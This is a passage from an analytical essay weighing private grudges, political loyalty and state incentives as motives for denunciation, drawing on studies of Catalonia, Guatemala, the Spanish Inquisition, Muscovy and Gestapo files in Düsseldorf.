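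Lawsuits over contracts in 1932 had no discernible effect on killings. Herreros and Domenech consider them a weaker sign of mobilisation than the evictions, because the lawsuits took place four years before the war, whereas the union and its political allies campaigned on the evictions in the election of February 1936. The lack of an effect supports the political view, since sharecroppers who had lost in court also had a grievance against a landlord. But losing one's land is much worse than losing a lawsuit, so the evictions may have caused more anger even without a campaign.

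The regression counts all civilian victims in a village, so it cannot show whether people were killing the landlords who had evicted them or right-wingers in general. Herreros and Domenech therefore compared the names of the dead with a list of 502 landowners who had evicted sharecroppers, and found that 28 of them (5.6 percent) had died in those months. The 28 deaths took place in 21 villages. The researchers had information on 17 of these villages from the Causa General, the Franco government's investigation of Republican crimes. In 11 of the 17, the files mentioned evicted sharecroppers as members of the revolutionary committee, as suspected perpetrators, or both. In Arbeca, for instance, four evicted sharecroppers sat on the committee that the investigators blamed for the crimes there.

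Franco's officials had strong reasons to exaggerate, as Herreros and Domenech acknowledge, and serving on a committee does not prove that someone gave it a landlord's name. The figure of 5.6 percent is hard to interpret without knowing what share of landowners who evicted nobody died. If the rate was the same for both groups, the killers were probably attacking landowners as a class. A much higher rate among those who had evicted someone would suggest that specific grievances also mattered, although the evictions were partly political.

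### What people mean by revenge

Revenge in a civil war may continue a feud that began before the war. In the Indian state of Karnataka, two families fell out over land in the 1970s, and several members of one family joined a Maoist insurgent group to get revenge. Kalyvas's argument fits such cases well, because the people involved would have been enemies even without the insurgency and used it to pursue their feud.

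A person who denounces someone may also be responding to something that happened during the war. In *Blood Revenge in Civil War*, Souleimanov, Siroky and Colombo quote a witness to the fighting around Mosul in 2016, who said that every militiaman there had his own revenge to take. The wrong they were avenging could itself be a denunciation, as when militiamen drove around with captured men tied to their cars and called on people to come and see the Islamic State member "who informed on me and my father".

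Souleimanov and colleagues focus mainly on blood revenge, which they define as an established custom in which an injured person or his kin retaliate against the culprit or, failing that, his male relatives. A man who doesn't retaliate loses his honour, and his family loses its standing. The duty to retaliate can last for decades. In 2005, a twenty-five-year-old in Crete attacked a distant relative of his uncle's killer to avenge the uncle's death in 1958.

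Such a duty can arise from an old feud or from a wartime killing, so its presence does not settle whether a motive came from the war. An angry person can decide that revenge is too dangerous, but someone under this duty faces disgrace if he does nothing. He may also be able to stop without disgrace if the other side makes amends. After American soldiers accidentally killed two Iraqi girls in 2003, their unit came under mortar fire from a nearby village that had been quiet. The firing stopped when the unit paid blood money through a local mediator.

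The duty of blood revenge may even deter denunciation. A former Chechen insurgent told Souleimanov and colleagues that it made little difference to him whether a random bullet killed his brother's murderer, because he had to kill the man himself. A man who feels this way gains little by giving the murderer's name to an army. Most cases in the study involve people who joined armed groups or attacked someone, so blood revenge may lead people to fight over injuries that elsewhere would have led them to denounce someone, though the study does not test this.

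Blood revenge can also make personal violence look political. Avengers who cannot find the culprit may attack his unit, or anyone on his side if they cannot reach the unit. After Irish peacekeepers killed a man in a firefight in Lebanon in 1980, his siblings murdered two Irish soldiers. Someone who knew only the victims' nationality would have missed the reason. But the siblings had no quarrel with any Irish soldier before the firefight, so their motive was both personal and a product of the war.

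Souleimanov and colleagues searched online sources for all 195 UN-recognised countries and found at least one episode of blood revenge between 1971 and 2021 in 62 of them. Of the 160 civil wars fought over about the same period, 110 took place in those countries. They call this heavy overrepresentation because the 62 are only about a third of all countries. But by their own estimate, these countries contain more than two-thirds of the world's population, so they have had roughly as many civil wars as their population would suggest. A country was included if it had a single episode anywhere, even if its war took place in a region without the custom. The study is also inconsistent about how deadly these wars were. They had more than twice as many battle deaths as other wars according to its introduction, but one and a half times as many according to its data section. The individual cases are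 better evidence than these totals that the duty to take revenge can draw people into a war.

### The Barcelona concierges

Both sides can cite Kalyvas's example of the Barcelona concierges. The wealthy families in their buildings were in danger because of their class, but the concierges often chose which families to denounce based on personal grudges.

In a hypothetical building with eight well-off families, the concierge has fallen out with one of them. When a militia patrol asks about enemies of the revolution, the concierge names that family. Someone who thinks denunciation is mainly political can point out that the concierge had disliked the family for years without endangering anyone's life. An accusation against them became deadly only because there was a revolution and they were rich. Without the grudge, the concierge might have named a different family, or the patrol might have searched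 the building anyway.

A defender of the private-ends view can reply that the patrol would have accepted any of the eight families as a target. The concierge left the other seven alone, though they were just as rich and suspect, so the quarrel can explain why this family suffered in a way that class cannot.

These arguments are compatible, because one explains why rich families were in danger and the other explains which of them the concierge named. But malicious denunciation is defined by the denouncer's main motive, so the private-ends view fits this case better if the grudge was personal. That may be hard to establish. If the family had treated the concierge with contempt for ten years, as it treated all its servants, the concierge's hatred would be personal but also a class grievance. Kalyvas's source said that the grudges went beyond class, but this is one resident's remark, and Kalyvas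 gives no list of victims to support it.

How much the concierges' grudges mattered depends partly on how many of the families at risk became victims. The grudges made little difference if militias took all eight families in most buildings, but if they usually took only one, something must have singled it out. Evidence on Catalan landowners suggests that there was often a lot of room for selection, since about 94 percent of those who had evicted sharecroppers survived the first months of the war or at least do not appear among the dead. Grudges are only one possible explanation for who died and who survived. Some landowners fled to Francoist territory, and local authorities may have protected others.

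### Feuds under party names

Balcells treats an evenly split vote as a sign of political rivalry, but in a small town it might reflect private feuds. Spencer found that Sri Lankan villagers often joined different parties because they were already enemies, and he thought much of village politics could be seen as domestic disputes carried on through parties. Because people expected party politics to cause trouble, they could use it as a cover for settling private scores. Spencer suggested that parties had become so well established partly because divided communities had no other everyday way to express their divisions.

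Balcells's results could support the private-ends view if Catalan towns were divided by family feuds. Suppose two families dominate a town, and each family's relatives, tenants and friends vote with it. If the families are equally strong, the election will be close, and they may also have a long and bitter feud. The town will score high on her index and may have many killings, but the feud will have caused both. Kalyvas quotes a similar account of the Irish Civil War, in which the IRA split along family and factional lines all over Ireland, with the Brennans against the Barretts in Clare and the Sweeneys against the O'Donnells in Donegal.

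One difficulty with this reply is that parties can also create feuds. In Colombia, the division between Liberals and Conservatives affected where people lived and whom they married, so a researcher who found a Liberal family feuding with a Conservative one could not assume that the feud came first. Bellver also counts against the reply. People there presumably had private quarrels, and if party labels were merely a cover, left-wing residents could have accused one another of fascism. Few people died there, though this may only mean that the council would not let the militia act on such accusations.

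To test the two views against each other, researchers would need records of who denounced whom, rather than totals for each town. They could link these to party membership lists and to pre-war records of lawsuits, land sales and marriages. If private quarrels were the main cause, people who had fought over land or an inheritance should have denounced each other even when they belonged to the same party. If political loyalty was the main cause, denouncers should mostly have named people in the other party, including many with whom they had no earlier dispute. Right-wingers who had once sued or evicted a committee member should also have been in no more danger than other right-wingers in the same town.

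To test separately for wartime revenge, researchers would have to find out whether people who denounced someone to the Francoists had lost relatives to the Left, and whether they named those responsible. If a widow named the men responsible for her husband's death, that would support Balcells's account. If she named a neighbour who had played no part in it but had fought her family in court in 1930, the killing may only have given her a believable accusation to make.

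Even with good records, it would be hard to tell private feuds from political loyalty as motives in a town where everyone on one side of a family feud belonged to the same party, because both motives would lead to the same accusations. Places where families and factions were split between parties, as some were in Iloilo, would be the most informative.

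## The case that armed actors create the denouncers

The private-ends view and the political view both start from the denouncer's motives. On the third view, those motives explain less than they seem to. Grudges and loyalties exist almost everywhere, so they cannot explain why denunciations are common at one time and rare at another. This view attributes the difference to whether an authority invites reports, pays for them or punishes people who keep quiet.

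Inviting people to report one another can have a large effect on its own. In The Wire's interview *See something say something*, the sociologist Patrick Bergemann, who has spent fifteen years studying why people report one another, gives the example of New York City during the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials encouraged people to report anyone who was not wearing a mask or keeping their distance, and thousands reported their neighbours within a couple of months. Some of those people probably disliked their neighbours already, but a year earlier it had not been an offence to stand too close to someone, and there was nobody to report it to.

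The strongest form of the third view is that an authority can supply the motive to denounce as well as the opportunity. A man who expects to burn at the stake unless he names a heretic may name someone he has nothing against, and he would have named nobody without the threat.

### San Pedro la Laguna

Benjamin Paul and William Demarest studied a death squad in San Pedro la Laguna, a Maya town in the Guatemalan highlands. For decades before 1980, the town's religious groups competed with one another, local politicians fought hard for power, and individuals feuded, but people settled these conflicts without killing anyone. Then the army recruited agents and spies there.

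The army was doing this all over the country. ODHAG's *REMHI TOMO 2* (2022), part of an inquiry into the war by the human rights office of Guatemala's Catholic archbishop, describes a system of continuous surveillance by military intelligence. The system depended largely on civilian informers, known as *orejas* ("ears"), and on military commissioners, the army's local representatives.

In San Pedro the army gave a small group of men exceptional power. As Kalyvas summarises the study, they used it to take revenge, to gain local influence and to get "money, liquor, and sex". They extorted money from residents and faked guerrilla activity. An army that values its agents for finding guerrillas gives them a reason to invent some. When a town appears to be full of guerrillas, people will also pay to stay off a list.

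Paul and Demarest argued that the army broke the peace by recruiting people in a way that exploited the town's divisions. They warned readers not to blame the killings on those divisions or on old scores. Kalyvas accepts the warning but thinks local conflicts still matter.

Paul and Demarest's argument is strongest on timing. The feuds had existed for decades, and the killings began only after the army recruited its agents. But the guerrilla war reached the area in the same period, and it is hard to separate the effects of recruitment and war in a single town. Chimbal, the occupied town where almost no one died, is also a problem for their argument. If its residents were right that they had not denounced one another, an army's demand for names is not enough to make people denounce their neighbors. But the army may never have given anyone in Chimbal the kind of power it gave the men in San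 Pedro.

San Pedro is also an unusual case of denunciation because the men worked for the army and took part in the violence themselves, which makes them closer to informers than to denouncers. Their story is good evidence of what a few residents may do with an army's support, but weaker evidence of what the other residents would have done if the army had only opened an office to take denunciations.

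An army can have this effect without intending it. In East Tennessee during the American Civil War, the Union army gave local Unionists extensive powers and made them partners in the occupation because it wanted to restore a loyal government quickly. A historian whom Kalyvas quotes writes that this gave the Unionists more opportunities to take revenge on secessionists and encouraged partisan violence. The Unionists had their own aims, which often caused problems for the Union commanders.

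### Rewards and quotas

In the Indian state of Punjab, where police fought Sikh militants in the 1980s and early 1990s, the police had a financial interest in finding terrorists. According to an account that Kalyvas quotes, they took sides in village quarrels over land and marriage. The side they backed would then register a false complaint that its opponent had links with terrorists. The police handled the quarrel as a terrorism case, and officers claimed the rewards. Their superiors protected them and rarely held them to account, and people with no connection to the militants ended up in desperate trouble.

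The villagers in these cases had real quarrels that would have existed without any insurgency, but the police added a reason to turn them into terrorism cases. A family in a land dispute could ordinarily go to court, turn to relatives, or leave the matter unresolved. Once an officer stood to earn money from the dispute, he had a reason to suggest winning it through a terrorism accusation. Taking one family's side also compromised that family, because it now depended on him. The account does not establish who usually made the first move. Punjab is another example of civilians using an armed actor, much like Kosovo or Khost, if the villagers usually approached the police. But if the police made the first move, they were recruiting denouncers from among people who had only wanted to win a land dispute.

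Unlike a reward, a quota puts pressure on officials who do nothing, because they have to explain why they missed it. The best-known example is the Phoenix programme, which the CIA and the South Vietnamese government ran in the late 1960s and early 1970s to break up the Vietcong's civilian organisation. Officials had quotas for "neutralising" suspected members, which meant killing them, capturing them or persuading them to change sides. Critics complained that officials met the quotas by arresting people on flimsy accusations and by counting villagers who had died in ordinary fighting as Vietcong organisers.

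If an official accepts weak accusations because he is short of names, a villager with a grudge has a much better chance of getting his enemy arrested, and word of this may spread. But an official who relabels the dead does not need a denouncer, so an inflated total is poor evidence that more people informed on their neighbours.

Vietnamese villagers were used to giving armed actors what they demanded. *A Theory of Irregular War I*, a chapter of Kalyvas's 2006 book, includes an American officer's description of a typical night and day for a rice farmer in the village of Hiep Hoa. At midnight the farmer might attend an antigovernment rally and act outraged while a Communist organiser watched. In the morning he might send his children to the new government school and vote in a local election while the government's hamlet chief watched. The Vietcong could then report that 90 percent of the villagers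 supported the revolution, and the village chief could report that more than 95 percent had voted, nearly all of them for anti-Communists. A farmer like this might also give either side a name to stay safe. But he may refuse to denounce a neighbour even if he attends rallies, because attending a rally harms nobody.

### The Inquisition changes its terms

*Denunciation and Social Control* (Bergemann 2017) uses two sets of historical records that allow a comparison of similar people with and without an incentive to denounce. Nobody made this comparison in San Pedro or Punjab.

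He distinguishes two models. In the coercion model, an authority uses incentives to get people to denounce others. Most of these incentives are threats or a general belief that denouncing someone will protect the denouncer from suspicion, but he also includes money and promotion. The authority can direct incentives at particular individuals or at a whole community. In the volunteer model, the authority is just as willing to receive denunciations but neither rewards them nor punishes silence. He expects coerced denouncers to consider what the authority wants to hear, and volunteers to consider whom they want to harm.

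This leads to predictions about whom people will name. Volunteers should name neighbours they know well and whose status is similar to their own, because people mostly compete with their equals. They should usually name only one person, since most people have few real enemies. People under pressure should name more people and more distant ones, and favour those who fit the authority's idea of an offender.

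The Spanish Inquisition provided the first test. Ferdinand and Isabella had set it up to find *conversos* (Jewish converts to Christianity and their descendants) who still followed Jewish practices in secret. When an inquisitor arrived in a village, he gave a sermon and announced an Edict of Grace. The villagers usually had thirty days to confess and tell him all they knew about others. He promised that those who did so would not stand trial or burn at the stake. Conversos had good reason to fear a trial, because the tribunal of Valencia convicted 99.4 percent of the people it tried between 1478 and 1530.

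The promise was mostly false. In Valencia, 88 percent of those who had cooperated during a grace period later stood trial anyway, because the inquisitors could always accuse them of holding something back. By 1500 this was widely known, and the Inquisition replaced the Edict of Grace with an Edict of Faith, which still urged people to denounce others but no longer offered them protection for it. Bergemann writes that the rest of the institution stayed the same.

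He translated and coded 554 complaints that the inquisitors' notaries recorded between 1486 and 1502 in a diocese in north-central Spain. He removed 86 complaints by Jews, whom the change did not affect. That left 171 from the years before 1500, when conversos were under pressure to denounce, and 297 from 1500 onwards.

| | Before 1500, with protection for denouncers | From 1500, without it |
|---|---|---|
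| Named someone in the same village | 48% | 63% |
| Average distance, if in another village | 108 km | 73 km |
| Named someone they knew well | 27% | 51% |
| Named someone they hardly knew | 56% | 29% |
| Named someone of the same sex | 68% | 80% |
| Named more than one person | 23% | 13% |
| Reported Jewish practices | 46% | 27% |
| Named someone who had died | 25% | 5% |

All these differences are statistically significant and in the direction he predicted. He also compared people's occupations, but the files rarely give both, and the small difference he found could easily be due to chance.

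The figures on the dead fit his argument especially well. Because the Inquisition also tried dead people, a man with thirty days to convince an inquisitor of his honesty would gain a good deal by naming them, and he would not have to endanger anyone he saw every day. He would gain nothing by naming them if he wanted to hurt a rival.

The pattern has other possible explanations. The inquisitors were new in the 1480s, and people could tell them about things they had seen or heard decades earlier. By 1500, people may already have reported many of these old stories. The early complaints would then include more dead people and more distant acquaintances even if the edict had made no difference. In 1492, between the two groups of complaints, the Crown also expelled all Jews who would not convert, so there may have been fewer Jewish practices left to report.

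The denouncers' identities are also uncertain. The records identify Jews by name but do not separate conversos from Christians without Jewish ancestry, who had not faced the same pressure. Bergemann argues that most were conversos, partly because historians have found this in other Spanish cities. He adds that the pattern would hardly have changed in 1500 if most had been other Christians. But this second argument assumes that the edict caused the change, which is what he is trying to prove. The pattern could also have changed because more of the denouncers after 1500 were other Christians reporting converso neighbours.

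### Prisoners of the tsar

A second comparison avoids the problem of time. In 1613 Mikhail Romanov became tsar of Russia after fifteen years of famine, invasion and political collapse. To help restore order, he used the Sovereign's Word and Deed, which required anyone who heard treasonable words or saw a treasonable act to report it. Officials interpreted treason broadly. People reported drunken insults, corruption and comparisons with the tsar, including one man's boast that he had the same beard as the sovereign.

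The law required people to report, but those who kept quiet showed no fear of punishment. Denouncers received no reward and took some risk, since an official could lock them up during the investigation and have them tortured if he thought they were hiding something. Bergemann therefore treats most of them as volunteers. Prisoners, by contrast, widely believed they might get out if they gave valuable information to someone important, and anyone who cried out about a Word or Deed during a beating could at least make it stop.

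From the 453 denunciations, he excluded those by nobles, who mostly reported uprisings as part of their duties, and a few from before Mikhail's reign. He then compared two groups, 177 denunciations by people who were in prison or being arrested or beaten, and 234 by free people. Prisoners named more than one person in 18 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent for free people. They named no one in 32 percent of cases, compared with 7 percent for free people. Nearly half the prisoners demanded to give their evidence to the tsar himself, whereas free people seldom cared who heard it.

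A denunciation that names no one comes almost entirely from the incentive. The prisoner has no enemy in mind, or at least does not mention one, and wants only to reach a higher official. Free people seem mostly to have had a particular person in mind from the start, and far more of those who later admitted lying gave spite as the reason. But prisoners may have been readier than free people to invent things, as Bergemann acknowledges, which weakens the comparison. They had also lost daily contact with their neighbours, which could explain why slightly fewer of them accused someone from their own region.

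An argument between two Cossacks in August 1626 illustrates how the state could contribute to a denunciation without offering a reward. In Patrick Bergemann's (2019) account, from an essay on his book *Judge Thy Neighbor*, Ivashko Vezema told Ortem Zharenyi that he was sick of his boasting and had already reported him to the sovereign. Zharenyi replied, "I wipe myself with your reports." Vezema denounced him for insulting the tsar, whose name would have appeared in a written report. Zharenyi explained that he had meant only Vezema's spoken reports, and the authorities had Vezema beaten for twisting his words. Boasting was not treason, so Vezema needed the law on the tsar's honour to use the state against Zharenyi. But the grudge was his own, and nobody had pressed him to denounce Zharenyi.

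These results support only part of the third view. When authorities threatened people or seemed to offer a way out of prison, people made accusations they probably would not have made otherwise. When authorities did little more than listen, people still came forward, even at some risk to themselves, mostly, it seems, to pursue personal quarrels. In his 2019 essay, Bergemann concludes that such people largely did not care about preventing crime and wanted the authorities to resolve personal conflicts, which is close to Kalyvas's view.

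The definition of "malicious" used for civil wars also covers denouncers who wish nobody harm. A converso who names a dead stranger to save his family acts for a personal reason unrelated to defending the faith, so his denunciation counts as malicious. Bergemann avoids the problem by treating both frightened and spiteful denouncers as self-interested, and then asking whether they hoped to gain from the authority or at the expense of a rival. Anyone counting malicious denunciations has to decide whether to include those made only out of fear.

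### More reports than the Nazis wanted

In Nazi Germany, the third country in Bergemann's book, the Gestapo relied heavily on voluntary denunciations. It had about one officer for every 10,000 residents. One historian counted more than 17,000 denunciations in 1937 under a single law. The Soviet Union, which put much more pressure on people to denounce, had about one secret police officer for every 500 residents. Bergemann concludes that a state can control people with fewer resources by letting them decide whom to report than by forcing them to report. He also suspects that people will then blame one another, rather than the state, for the results. He admits that the Soviet Union had other reasons for employing so many police.

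Volunteers do not necessarily report what an authority wants to know. Nazi officials argued about what to do with thousands of petty reports that were not worth pursuing under their own rules. Bergemann told The Wire that Hitler complained of "a sea of denunciations and human meanness". Official demand alone does not easily explain why so many denunciations went beyond what officials wanted. But officials kept the system, and each petty report that led to an arrest gave other people a reason to send in their own.

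The state's part in a denunciation may be clear even when nobody knows the informer's motive. In the summer of 1942 Maria von Lingen, a countess in Silesia, left for Italy with her radio still tuned to the BBC. Her housekeeper, nanny and kitchen maid noticed and denounced her. Zoë Waxman (2019), in a review of *Judge Thy Neighbor*, suggests resentment or jealousy but thinks it may be impossible to know. The three women may have hated their employer, believed in the Nazi cause, or feared what would happen if someone found out they had known. Whatever their motive, they could do her serious harm by reporting what they saw only because the state had made listening to the BBC a crime.

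Authorities can also demand names and get none. The historian Henry Kamen, whom Bergemann cites, found that the Inquisition was powerless where ordinary people refused to cooperate. People in many united communities in Spain hardly feared it. The inquisitors preached much the same sermon everywhere, so the difference in cooperation must have come from the villages.

### Reporting channels since 2022

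Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia has punished people under laws against "discrediting" its armed forces and spreading what it calls false information about them. These laws gave people grounds to report a remark heard in a shop or a classroom to the police. In 2024 a Moscow court sentenced Nadezhda Buyanova, a paediatrician in her late sixties, to five and a half years in prison. The mother of a patient, a boy whose father had died in the war, had accused her of saying during an appointment that Russian soldiers were legitimate targets for Ukraine. Buyanova denied saying this. If grief and anger drove the mother, her motive came from the war rather than from an old quarrel, and the political view explains it best. The third view explains why a complaint about a doctor could end in prison.

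In occupied territory a report can be even simpler to make. A pro-Russian blogger in Crimea runs a Telegram channel named after SMERSH, Stalin's wartime counter-intelligence service. People send him the names or social media posts of residents who seem to support Ukraine. He has published videos of these residents apologising, and the authorities have fined or jailed some of them. The sender needs only a phone and a screenshot, and does not have to give a reason. A Ukrainian song on someone's page may be evidence of loyalty to Ukraine, but the person who reports it may be acting out of Russian patriotism, a grudge against a former wife, or both.

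People in the United States can report someone to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) through a public tip line, by phone or online. Bergemann told his interviewer that the Trump administration had encouraged people to use the tip line for all sorts of things, including reporting anyone they thought was undocumented. He compared this to the early 1950s, when American officials urged citizens to denounce one another for left-wing activities. He also mentioned a presidential directive that requires federal employees to expose colleagues who keep promoting diversity programmes, and a 2021 Texas law that offers money to people who act against anyone who helped with an abortion.

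The consequences are very different from those in Russia. A Russian court can imprison someone for a remark about the war. A person whom ICE arrests after a tip may be detained and deported, which can break up a family, but the legal question is whether that person has a right to be in the country. A spiteful caller who reports a citizen is much less likely to do lasting harm, provided that officials check. In Bergemann's view, false reports become common where authorities punish people with little investigation. But he also points out that an investigation can itself harm an innocent person, through a damaged reputation or the cost of a defence.

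People also use American terrorism tip lines for personal reasons. Steve Hewitt, who wrote a history of informers, describes frequent false leads from people who wanted asylum or some other favour from the government, or revenge on an enemy. Bergemann explains that a democratic government might keep a hotline despite the bad tips if missing one attack would be worse than having to sort through them. A government can therefore help people pursue grudges without wanting to.

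A researcher with access to the tips could test his two models on these channels without asking anyone about their motives. People who call the ICE tip line without expecting anything in return should mostly name people they know, such as a tenant, a competitor or a relative's partner. People who report for money should more often name strangers.

### How many reports, and against whom

An obvious objection to the third view is that incentives can explain how many reports an authority receives but not who is named in them. In the Guatemalan hamlet of Emol Central, the army told the leader of the local militia to make an example of the area's "subversives", and he chose his victims from Kotoh, whose people were Emol Central's traditional rivals. The army's order explains why he killed but not why he chose people from Kotoh. Kalyvas makes a similar point about a collection of studies of Guatemala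 by Robert Carmack and his colleagues. In almost every killing in it that looked indiscriminate, local people had helped to draw up the army's lists or had intervened against old enemies.

Bergemann's results are the best answer to this objection, because people under pressure named more strangers and more of the dead, and some prisoners named nobody. A converso in 1490 may well have had a rival in his own village, but it could be safer to give the inquisitor the name of someone who lived three days' walk away. So the incentive affected who was in danger as well as how many reports there were.

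The same records provide little evidence of how many reports an incentive produces. More of the surviving Spanish complaints come from the three years without an offer of protection than from the fourteen years before. But parts of the archive are missing, so these complaints cannot show whether people denounced more or less once the pressure had gone.

The objection still has some force. Even under the Edict of Grace, 48 percent of the complaints were against someone in the denouncer's own village and 27 percent were against someone the denouncer knew well. Old grudges could have motivated many of these complaints. A preference for distant acquaintances also doesn't explain why someone chose one over another.

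The effect of incentives on private feuds may depend largely on who receives them. Threatening or paying civilians may lead them to set their feuds aside, while rewarding the officials who collect the names may give those feuds more power than they would otherwise have had. The inquisitors made their offer to the villagers, who then had a reason to choose whichever name would best satisfy the Inquisition. In Punjab the reward went to police officers, and an officer who wanted a terrorism case had little reason to care which of two quarrelling families the accused came from. He could let the family he was backing choose, and it would name someone from the other. Quotas for officials could work in the same way.

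## How much denunciation is malicious, and how researchers can tell

The private-ends view implies that most denouncers act for personal reasons, while on the political view only a minority do. On the third view, the proportion should vary with what the armed actor offers or threatens. Counting motives would help to decide between these views, but few places have the records to do it. The best-studied records are those of the Gestapo, which usually opened a file on each person it investigated and often noted how the case had begun.

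### Counting motives in Düsseldorf

Mann (1979), in *Politische Penetration und gesellschaftliche Reaktion*, drew a sample of 825 cases from the Gestapo's personal files in Düsseldorf, about 70 percent of which had survived. Reports from members of the public had started 213 of them (26 percent). This was the most common origin, ahead of information from other control organisations (17 percent), the Gestapo's own observations and agents (15 percent) and statements made under interrogation (13 percent). Mann thought the true share was at least a third, because people could tell a party official or a charity collector what they knew, and the Gestapo's file might then mention only that intermediary.

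Mann also looked for the motive behind each of the 213 denunciations. He classed 80 of them (37 percent, as he rounds it) as attempts to settle a private conflict and 50 (24 percent) as acts of loyalty to the regime. He found no motive in the files for the remaining 83 (39 percent). Of the 80 private denunciations, 28 came from disputes between people in the same building, 15 from family quarrels, and 18 from trouble at work, business rivalry or other economic causes. He put the other 19 under "miscellaneous".

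Mann concluded that political denouncers were clearly in the minority. His figures support this only if many of the 83 unexplained cases also had private motives. Depending on how those 83 are classified, loyalty to the Nazis could account for up to 62 percent of all cases, or private motives for up to 77 percent.

One of his cases shows how easily a private motive could have been counted as unknown. In July 1935 an anonymous caller told the Gestapo that a building worker was hiding a Communist leaflet. Officers found it in his sofa and arrested him and his wife. The next day a man telephoned to say that he had planted it out of revenge. He was the wife's lover and had written the leaflet to get rid of her husband, but he felt guilty when the police arrested her too. He gave himself up only when he realised they were about to identify him, and a court sent him to prison for two and a half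 years. If the Gestapo had not arrested the wife, the file might have contained only an anonymous tip and a leaflet that confirmed it.

Mann noticed that denouncers and the people they named almost always seemed to belong to the same social class. This fits Bergemann's prediction that volunteers will report their equals. But people in the same apartment building tend to be of the same class, so a loyal Nazi who reported what he heard through the wall would produce a similar pattern.

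### Which files, and who counts as a denouncer

Vandana Joshi used the same archive to study women who denounced others. In *Verhaltensmuster von Frauen im NS Alltag (1933-1945)* (2002), she points out that Mann left out eleven of the fifty-two categories in the Düsseldorf index, including Jews and foreign workers. He also took every file from small categories such as music and sabotage but only one in ten from large ones such as the Communist Party. In her view, his sample therefore under-represents the people most exposed to denunciation.

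The effect on Mann's 26 percent is harder to predict than Joshi suggests. Another of the large categories was cases under the Law Against Malicious Gossip, which made it a crime to criticise the state or the party. Joshi reports that more than 80 percent of those files began with a denunciation, so including more of them would have raised Mann's figure. But she also found that the Gestapo mostly caught Communists through raids, house searches and spies, so including more Communist files would have lowered it. Mann also extended his random sample in places by following links from one person to another, which is another reason not to treat his percentages as exact.

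Robert Gellately studied Gestapo files from Würzburg on Jews, a group that Mann had left out. Joshi reports that about 57 percent of Gellately's cases began with information from the population. Part of the gap between 26 and 57 percent comes from the difference between the groups, and part from how the cases were coded. Many files open with a phrase such as "as we have learned here", with no source given. Mann coded these cases as the Gestapo's own observation, while Gellately coded them as information from the public.

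Joshi thinks Gellately was too generous. The files often named a private person who had brought information, but seldom an officer who had been doing his job. She cites a letter of January 1943 in which the Vienna Gestapo told its Düsseldorf colleagues, on confidential information, that a woman working as a chemist in their city was Jewish. If a neighbour had denounced her, the tip would presumably have gone to the Düsseldorf office.

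Joshi's own sample included 138 files on Jews, from four categories in which she expected to find many denunciations.

| | Mann | Gellately | Joshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 825 from Düsseldorf, none from the categories for Jews and foreign workers | Files on Jews in Würzburg | 138 files on Jews in Düsseldorf |
| Begun by a denunciation | 26% | About 57% | 44% |
| Files with a vague opening | Counted as the Gestapo's own observation | Counted as reports from the public | Mostly counted as of unknown origin |

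Forty-three of Joshi's 138 files were of unknown origin. If denouncers were behind all of them, her 44 percent would become 75 percent.

None of the percentages in the table measures motive. Joshi concludes that denouncers' motives were mostly private, and she notes that the great majority did not belong to the Nazi Party. But party membership is a weak test of loyalty, because people who never joined could still have hated Jews or admired Hitler.

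### Eric Johnson's objection

Gellately's work helped change the picture of the Gestapo. *Soziale Kontrolle im NS-Regime* (Ruckenbiel 2003) describes how the Gestapo had seemed an all-knowing instrument of terror but came to look like an office of overworked bureaucrats who kept control only because the public helped them so much. The historian Eric Johnson objected that this new picture shifted too much of the responsibility for the terror from Gestapo officers to ordinary Germans.

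Joshi's findings support him, since the Gestapo did not need neighbours to find most Communists. Mann's figures also support him if privately motivated denunciations are measured against all his cases. Only 80 of the 825, fewer than one in ten, are known to have begun with one. A historian could therefore conclude that malice was the most common motive among denouncers but explained only a small part of what the Gestapo did.

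Johnson also called it a myth that wives denounced their husbands. Joshi found fifteen who had, eleven of them under the malicious-gossip law. These cases show that it happened, but not how often, because she went looking for them. After finding some of these wives in a first batch of 70 malicious-gossip files, she added another 70, partly by choosing cases that had gone on to a special court. Another 50 files from the surrounding countryside contained none.

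Many of these wives wanted to stop their husbands from beating them. By the usual definition they were malicious denouncers, but few people would call a woman malicious for denouncing a husband who had broken her leg. Any percentage for "malice" in the Gestapo files includes people like her along with the man who planted the leaflet.

### Innocent victims

There is some evidence of how often armed actors in civil wars punished the wrong people. Kalyvas's 2006 book cites two examples. The historian Peter Hart compared the IRA's victims in County Cork between 1916 and 1923 with British intelligence records, and concluded that most of those it punished as informers had not informed. By mid-2000, Peruvian authorities had released 1,089 people wrongly convicted of terrorism.

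This is evidence of error, which can have many causes besides malice. The IRA may have suspected a man because he had once served in the British army, without anyone denouncing him. A Peruvian court may have convicted someone on the word of a frightened prisoner, or of a neighbour who mistook him for a guerrilla. The Peruvian figure also isn't an error rate. To calculate one, a researcher would need to know how many people were convicted, and would have to assume that the authorities had found every mistake.

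A low error rate would not rule out malice either, because a spiteful accusation can be true, as in Telavåg.

### What the records leave out

Denouncers often hide what they did from other people, but they usually give the police their names. Only 7 of Mann's 213 denouncers were anonymous. But the denouncer named in the file may not be the person with the grudge. In August 1938 a businessman told the Düsseldorf Gestapo that his Jewish landlord, whom Joshi calls Leo, had been having an affair with a maid. He had heard this from a couple named Reichmann. Frau Reichmann had once worked for Leo and said he had made advances to her. She supplied much of the evidence, and named another woman who could supply more. A researcher who recorded only the businessman's motive would miss hers. Joshi lists such women separately, as accomplices.

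Even so, Düsseldorf is an easy case to study. Its state archive holds about 70,000 Gestapo files, because the Gestapo kept several copies of its papers and failed to destroy them all in 1945. Nothing similar exists for most civil wars. *A Theory of Irregular War I* quotes an account of what it calls the twilight zones of the German-occupied Soviet Union, where German garrisons held nominal control and partisans raided by night. People there had good reason to denounce their neighbours in secret, and partisans had good reason to destroy any record of the names they were given.

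The best records come from places where one state was firmly in charge, so a percentage from Düsseldorf may not hold in a village that two armies were fighting over. The well-known individual cases are not a fair sample either. Ruckenbiel observes that the published studies of single denunciations in Nazi Germany all involve cruel punishments. A petty report that led to a warning is less likely to have been written about.

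Accusers also write what they think the authorities want to read. In June 1939 a woman whom Joshi calls Frau Hof reported her husband to the Düsseldorf police. She described years of beatings, his drinking and his venereal disease, then wrote, "And now to the main point: He is left oriented". Most readers would take the abuse to be her main complaint. She was unusual only in showing her private grievance so openly alongside the political charge. A more practised writer might have kept the politics and left out the beatings.

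If she had gone to the Gestapo in person, an officer would have written her statement for her. Joshi explains that these statements read as continuous narratives even when they came from questions and answers, and that the officer was mainly interested in the political part. Some of the loyal phrases in the files may therefore be the officer's words.

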